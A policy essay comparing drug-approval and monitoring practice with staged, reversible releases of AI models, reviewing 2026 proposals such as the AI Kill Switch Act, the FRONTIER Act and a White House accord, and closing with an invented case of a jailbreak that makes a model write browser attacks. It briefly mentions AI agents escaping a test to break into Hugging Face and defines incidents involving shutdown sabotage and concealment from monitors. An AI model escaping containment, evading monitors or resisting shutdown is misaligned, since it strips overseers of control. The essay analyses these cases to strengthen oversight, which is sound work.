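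Regulators can approve a drug for a serious disease on less complete evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this accelerated approval, and the EU has a similar conditional authorisation. The company can start selling the drug but must finish further studies, and the regulator can withdraw approval if these don't confirm the benefit.

Regulators keep monitoring a drug after approving it because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one such case. If 300,000 patients later take the drug, about 30 will suffer the side effect. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to the regulator. A single illness may have nothing to do with the drug, so the regulator looks for patterns across the reports.

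The multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri was withdrawn from sale and later returned. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004, based on the first year of two-year trials. On 28 February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales after learning that two trial patients had apparently developed a rare brain infection and one of them had died. Researchers then re-examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and confirmed three cases in total, or about one in 1,000.

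The FDA allowed Tysabri back on the market in June 2006. The drug had not changed, but researchers now had an estimate of the risk, and the FDA had restricted who could get it. Patients had to enrol in a programme, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could supply the drug, and doctors had to check patients regularly for signs of the infection. Mythos 5 also returned with restrictions in June 2026, to organisations that officials had approved.

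Developers could also give each stage a purpose, as clinical trials do. Before phase 3 begins, researchers write down what they will measure and how many patients they need. OpenAI did not publish a question that partners' use of the GPT-5.6 preview was supposed to answer. Testers could also compare groups, as researchers do in phase 3. They could give one group of security specialists the new model and another group existing tools, then count how many difficult attacks each group completes in a test environment. The results could help settle disputes like the one over the Fable 5 bypass.

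The statistics of drug trials don't transfer well to AI releases. Attackers search for jailbreaks, whereas patients in a trial aren't looking for ways to make the drug harmful. Once one attacker publishes a method, thousands can copy it, while one patient's bad reaction doesn't normally cause the same reaction in others. Months without a known jailbreak are therefore weaker evidence of safety than months without a side effect. Trusted partners are also a poor sample of future users, because the developer chose them for being unlikely to misuse the model.

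Drug development also takes years, during which the chemical stays the same. An AI developer may replace a model within months and change its safeguards within hours, so a long trial's results could describe a version no longer in use. Harm from a model is also harder to trace than harm from a drug, since the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model or know that the attacker did. A developer can partly make up for this by searching its records of prompts and answers for misuse. These records are more direct evidence than a drug company gets from pharmacy sales.

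Regulators approve a drug for named diseases, and in many countries doctors may also prescribe it for others. Nobody could run a separate trial for each use of a general-purpose model. A regulator could instead require evidence in phases for a few dangerous functions, such as creating working attacks on software, and leave the developer free to release the rest.

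## Which institutions could run staged and reversible releases?

Aviation and medicines regulators can halt a product and publish the conditions for its return because that is their permanent job. No US agency has that job for AI models. Proposals made in 2026 would give parts of it to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department, licensed auditors, or evaluators working in developers' offices.

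### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to shut the system down, cut off its users, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use.

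The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days, acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consider measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The rules would also have to account for the risk that a measure disrupts critical infrastructure.

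After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and logs and, as far as practicable, tell customers how the order affects them. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit.

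Anthropic had no such timetable in June. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for restoring access. A company that fixed the problem in the second week would have missed the 48-hour window and would have to persuade the issuing official to lift the order.

The definition of a covered incident would also exclude much of what worried officials in 2026. The incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It must also involve sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass by testing the model, and nobody reported any harm from it, so the Secretary probably couldn't have used this bill to issue the June order.

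The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because it began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test's task. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill, and they have reason to, since Lieu uses such break-ins to argue for it. His office reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that he wanted Congress to pass the bill this year. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* still listed the bill as in committee at the end of August.

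### Separating the tester from the enforcer

The Atlantic Council proposes three reforms in response to the Fable 5 order. Under the first, the Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including which capabilities trigger a review, how much notice is given and how to appeal. Congress would then write these criteria into law. Under the second, CAISI would test models, CISA would supply threat information, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, could restrict a model only if CAISI had issued a written finding.

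The third reform would require the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model in an emergency. The government would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The suspension order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

With the expiry date, officials would have to show why a restriction should continue, and the developer wouldn't have to prove that its model was safe. Thirty days is generous to the government, though, since the entire Fable 5 shutdown was shorter. The evidence requirement is too strict on the government, because if officials must wait for broad, ongoing harm, they can't act on a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used yet. A better standard might require that independent testers have reproduced a dangerous capability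 that attackers can't easily get elsewhere.

The Atlantic Council notes that, under its own design, companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to a restriction. It therefore suggests that the threshold for review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. A threshold based on computing cost, like the one in the Kill Switch Act, would meet this condition, although it would be a weak indicator of what a model can do.

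Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it, from the model to the servers that run the agent's program. Authorities would also get emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, and supervisors and independent evaluators would get an enforceable right to the evidence. The Kill Switch Act is narrower and might not require anything of a company that only rents out the servers on which a customer's agent runs.

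Perez also wants fallbacks for when a stop fails, because he thinks law should treat failure in such complex systems as normal. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations, for example, would need a way to schedule them without AI. Stopping the model would then do less harm, and an official could order it with less hesitation.

### Licensed auditors

Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The bill focuses on evidence. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. None of these duties would by itself take a model offline. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far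 the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he saw flaws in it. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The government would license private verification bodies to assess AI developers. PolicyRisk (2026) explains that these bodies would be broadly immune from lawsuits over harms connected with their assessments, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would risk auditing a model that might contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack. But an auditor that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful, so it would have to face a credible threat of losing its licence.

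The bill would also exempt assessment reports from freedom of information requests. The reports could contain trade secrets or working attacks, which is a reason to keep parts of them confidential. But a blanket exemption would cover the whole report, which fits poorly with Trahan's wish for pre-release review to happen in public. Publishing each auditor's conclusion without the technical details would let outsiders see which developers had passed.

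Two California bills introduced in 2025 also deal with private assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury or property damage could use the certificate in its defence. That gives developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier, because a lenient certifier's certificate would protect them in court as well as a strict one's. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol in a state register, through which people could report misconduct.

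Amodei opposes the kind of trade in SB 813. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability. He is asking for a stricter regime here than a company interested only in protecting itself would want.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator with this access could see a problem months before a launch, when the developer can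 still fix it easily.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside large banks. But a bank supervisor works for an authority that can issue orders, while an embedded evaluator is there with the developer's permission. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. It adds that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became binding by statute only later.

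According to thezvi, access has turned out narrower than promised because companies also want to protect their intellectual property. He expects audits to have little effect unless someone specifies what happens after a bad result. He also doubts that much can be learned from paperwork, since Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

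Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a standard that outsiders could check. For each important decision, a company would name the person responsible and the date the arrangement took effect. It would publish a number, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. It would also show that it had used its power to stop a system or had tested that power under independent observation, or admit that it had done neither. They suggest that companies first publish this information, then sign contracts giving an outsider the power to stop a system, with legislation to follow later. A contract could give embedded evaluators real power without action by Congress, but the developer would have to agree to it.

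### Amodei's proposed law

In his November essay, Amodei proposes following voluntary access with legislation. The government or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. Officials could block a model's commercial release, or even its training and internal use, if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants these decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they are not arbitrary or secretive.

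Anthropic's CEO had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI before it used such a power against his company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) appeared on 10 June, two days before the Fable 5 order. After the order, Anthropic objected that such a power should be part of a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Another proposal would slow the use of AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait applies to internal research, so the developer could in principle sell the model to the public during the wait.

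Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long the wait would delay automation. If the wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept to its own voluntary 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the wait but thinks it should be longer.

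It would also be hard to police. Tech Trenches points out that under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as both. Embedded evaluators could check individual projects if they had access to them and a definition of safety research written by someone other than the company.

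For longer blocks, Amodei would have an agency such as CAISI set capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he does not say what the thresholds should be. Lifland prefers a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure more easily than safety. He still supports giving the government a blocking power, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interest against their own.

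### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the launch, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's (2026) *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

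On 3 December, officials and the companies set the first dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA. The companies are also to announce by then a process for internal controls that detect problems such as a model getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of independent board members should have met by then to review compliance.

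The Accord's deadlines are more specific than the promises in most company safety policies, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the Accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. The company chooses the auditor, and none of the deadlines gives the auditor power to stop a model. An auditor who found a serious problem a week before a launch would have to rely on the board to act.

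The table compares the proposals that deal most directly with halting a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | How long | Appeal | Return of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has happened | No limit | The Secretary, within five days; the D.C. Circuit | No procedure |
| Atlantic Council | BIS, on a written CAISI finding | Broad, ongoing harm | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | Published criteria would set out the process | Automatic if officials don't renew |
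| Amodei's blocking power | Government | Unacceptable risk to the public | Until safety matches capability | Part of a defined administrative process | When safety catches up |
| White House Accord | The company | Its own monitoring and an external auditor | The company chooses | None | The company chooses |

### Would large companies capture the regulator?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to bring about "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He thought the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay, arguing that regulating laboratories that can afford many lawyers lets established companies write the rules and then keep competitors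 out.

Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, largely exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His new proposals would likewise apply only to frontier companies. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. A company trying to lock in favourable rules would be more likely to ask for a single federal law that overrode the states.

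This is a good answer to the claim that the rules would crush small start-ups, but it is less convincing for a company that grows large enough to challenge Anthropic. Once such a company passes the revenue threshold, it has to do for the first time what its competitors have practised for years. The answer also doesn't address influence over the regulator. CAISI or a licensed auditor would learn much of what it knows from the leading developers, and its staff could later work for them.

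The Accord is the most exposed to capture because the companies hire their own auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would at least decide who may audit. The government could reduce the remaining pressure on auditors by assigning them to companies, paying them from a common fee and making them wait before taking jobs with a developer they assessed. The Kill Switch Act relies on public officials, who don't depend on a developer for business but would still need the developer's engineers to explain the system.

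### Would officials use the power for political ends?

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI with human interests but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The concern is reasonable after a year in which the administration fought Anthropic over a defence contract and held back the company's models.

The Kill Switch Act gives one political appointee the power to issue an order and to decide the first appeal. The Atlantic Council's division of duties between CAISI and BIS looks safer, but both belong to the Commerce Department, so the same Secretary can put pressure on each. A written finding would still help, because officials would find it harder to punish a critic if they had to publish criteria in advance and show a court how the model met them.

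Lifland doubts that any process can remove contested judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk isn't good enough. He is probably right, which makes expiry dates and outside review more important, because they limit the damage from an order even when nobody can prove why the official issued it. Private evaluators are a weaker tool for political pressure because they can't stop a model, though a government that licenses them could threaten to revoke the licence of one whose findings it disliked.

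### Where would the testers come from?

All of these designs need people who understand frontier models well enough to test them but don't work for a developer. The Atlantic Council, which wants CAISI to lead the testing, admits that the centre would have to grow. The Kill Switch Act would also require CISA to use audits, inspections or other technical checks to verify that a company had carried out an order.

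The Accord adds to the demand, since six companies need external auditors by the end of December. The supply is so small that the same non-profit, METR, examined Anthropic's development speed and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Licensing private firms, which can pay closer to what developers offer, could bring in more people but also draw testers away from CAISI. Perez's duty to keep systems stoppable needs fewer specialists in an emergency, because companies would build and test the means of stopping in advance. Someone would still have to judge when to use them.

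### When may competitors agree to wait?

American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back their next models until March, they would risk a lawsuit even if their motive was safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

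Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company can avoid this problem by acting alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. A strong practical reason to impose the same wait on every company by law is that this would also avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the law instead of coordinating with each other.

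The Accord carries less antitrust risk than an agreement on launch dates because it concerns auditors and internal controls. Standards for describing a jailbreak's severity are also unlikely to restrict sales. Having officials at a meeting doesn't automatically make an agreement lawful, but Congress can explicitly protect companies, as it did in the Defense Production Act for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. An embedded evaluator who works at two developers could carry launch plans from one to the other, so evaluators' contracts would have to forbid it.

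### An illustration: a jailbreak on a widely used model

The following case is invented, and no current law provides for it. It combines the Atlantic Council's separation of tester and enforcer with a lower bar for evidence and a shorter expiry date. Cobalt is a hosted model with tens of millions of users. On the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, a researcher at a bank reports a prompt that makes Cobalt write working attacks on web browsers. The table lists the office that makes each decision, and the public record would include the officeholder's name.

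| Step | Decision-maker | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer's head of safeguards | Two hours, to 11:00 on 1 March | Confirms the report and sends it to CAISI |
| Independent test | Director of CAISI | 48 hours, to 11:00 on 3 March | CAISI and a licensed laboratory reproduce the jailbreak and sign a finding |
| Narrowest sufficient restriction | Head of BIS | Six hours, to 17:00 on 3 March | Switches off attack-writing and long security tasks for unvetted accounts, after two hours' warning |
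| Written reasons | Head of BIS | With the order; public summary within 24 hours | Explains why milder measures would fail; Congress gets the full finding within 48 hours |
| Expiry | Head of BIS | 14 days, to 19:00 on 17 March | The restriction ends unless new evidence justifies renewal |
| Rapid review | A federal judge | Appeal by 17:00 on 5 March; ruling within 72 hours | Upholds the order but exempts reviews of a customer's own code |
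| Retest | Director of CAISI | 72 hours from 17:00 on 9 March | Tests the developer's new safeguard on fresh targets |
| Stepwise restoration | Director of CAISI | From 12 to 17 March | Business accounts return first, then a tenth of the others, then everyone |

The testers try the jailbreak on 20 recently discovered browser flaws, and Cobalt writes a working attack for 14 of them. The best publicly available alternative, including open-weight models, manages 3. The difference is too large to be luck, so the jailbreak gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. If Cobalt had also managed about 3, the case would have ended on Wednesday, and the developer could have fixed the jailbreak without an order.

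The head of BIS then has to begin with the mildest measure. The developer has a quick filter for the reported prompt, but the testers got past it by rewording the prompt. Suspending the suspicious accounts wouldn't be enough either, since anyone can open a new one. Switching off the dangerous functions for unvetted accounts works in the tests, so a full shutdown would be unlawful under this procedure. Security teams that the developer has already vetted keep the full model, and people who use Cobalt to write letters or plan lessons never notice the order.

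The developer appeals because the order also blocks programmers from checking their own code. The judge works outside the Commerce Department, unlike the directors of CAISI and BIS. She reads the classified part of the finding in private, sees that the tests revealed no special danger in such checks, and orders the developer to allow them again within a day.

On 9 March the developer submits a new safeguard. Under the requirements already set in the order, a jailbroken Cobalt may do no better on 20 fresh flaws than the alternative did, and the safeguard may block no more than 2% of ordinary programming requests. The safeguard passes, with 2 of 20 attacks succeeding and 1.5% of ordinary requests blocked. But 20 flaws are too few to prove that the problem is solved, since the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 30%. The director of CAISI therefore restores access in steps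 and watches for new attacks after each one. If the director neither approves nor refuses a step within 24 hours, it goes ahead.

An attacker who already has the jailbreak could do a lot of damage during the two days of testing. If the developer's logs showed attacks in progress, the head of BIS could impose the same restriction on Monday for up to 72 hours, without waiting for the finding. It would lapse on Thursday unless the test supported it. The judge would also review each emergency restriction, because officials might be tempted to call every case urgent.

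The procedure would be expensive to staff. Keeping one tester on duty at all hours takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. Keeping four on duty would take about 20. Assuming $300,000 a year each for pay and equipment, the team would cost $6 million a year, or 60% of CAISI's $10 million budget, not counting reviews of models before launch.
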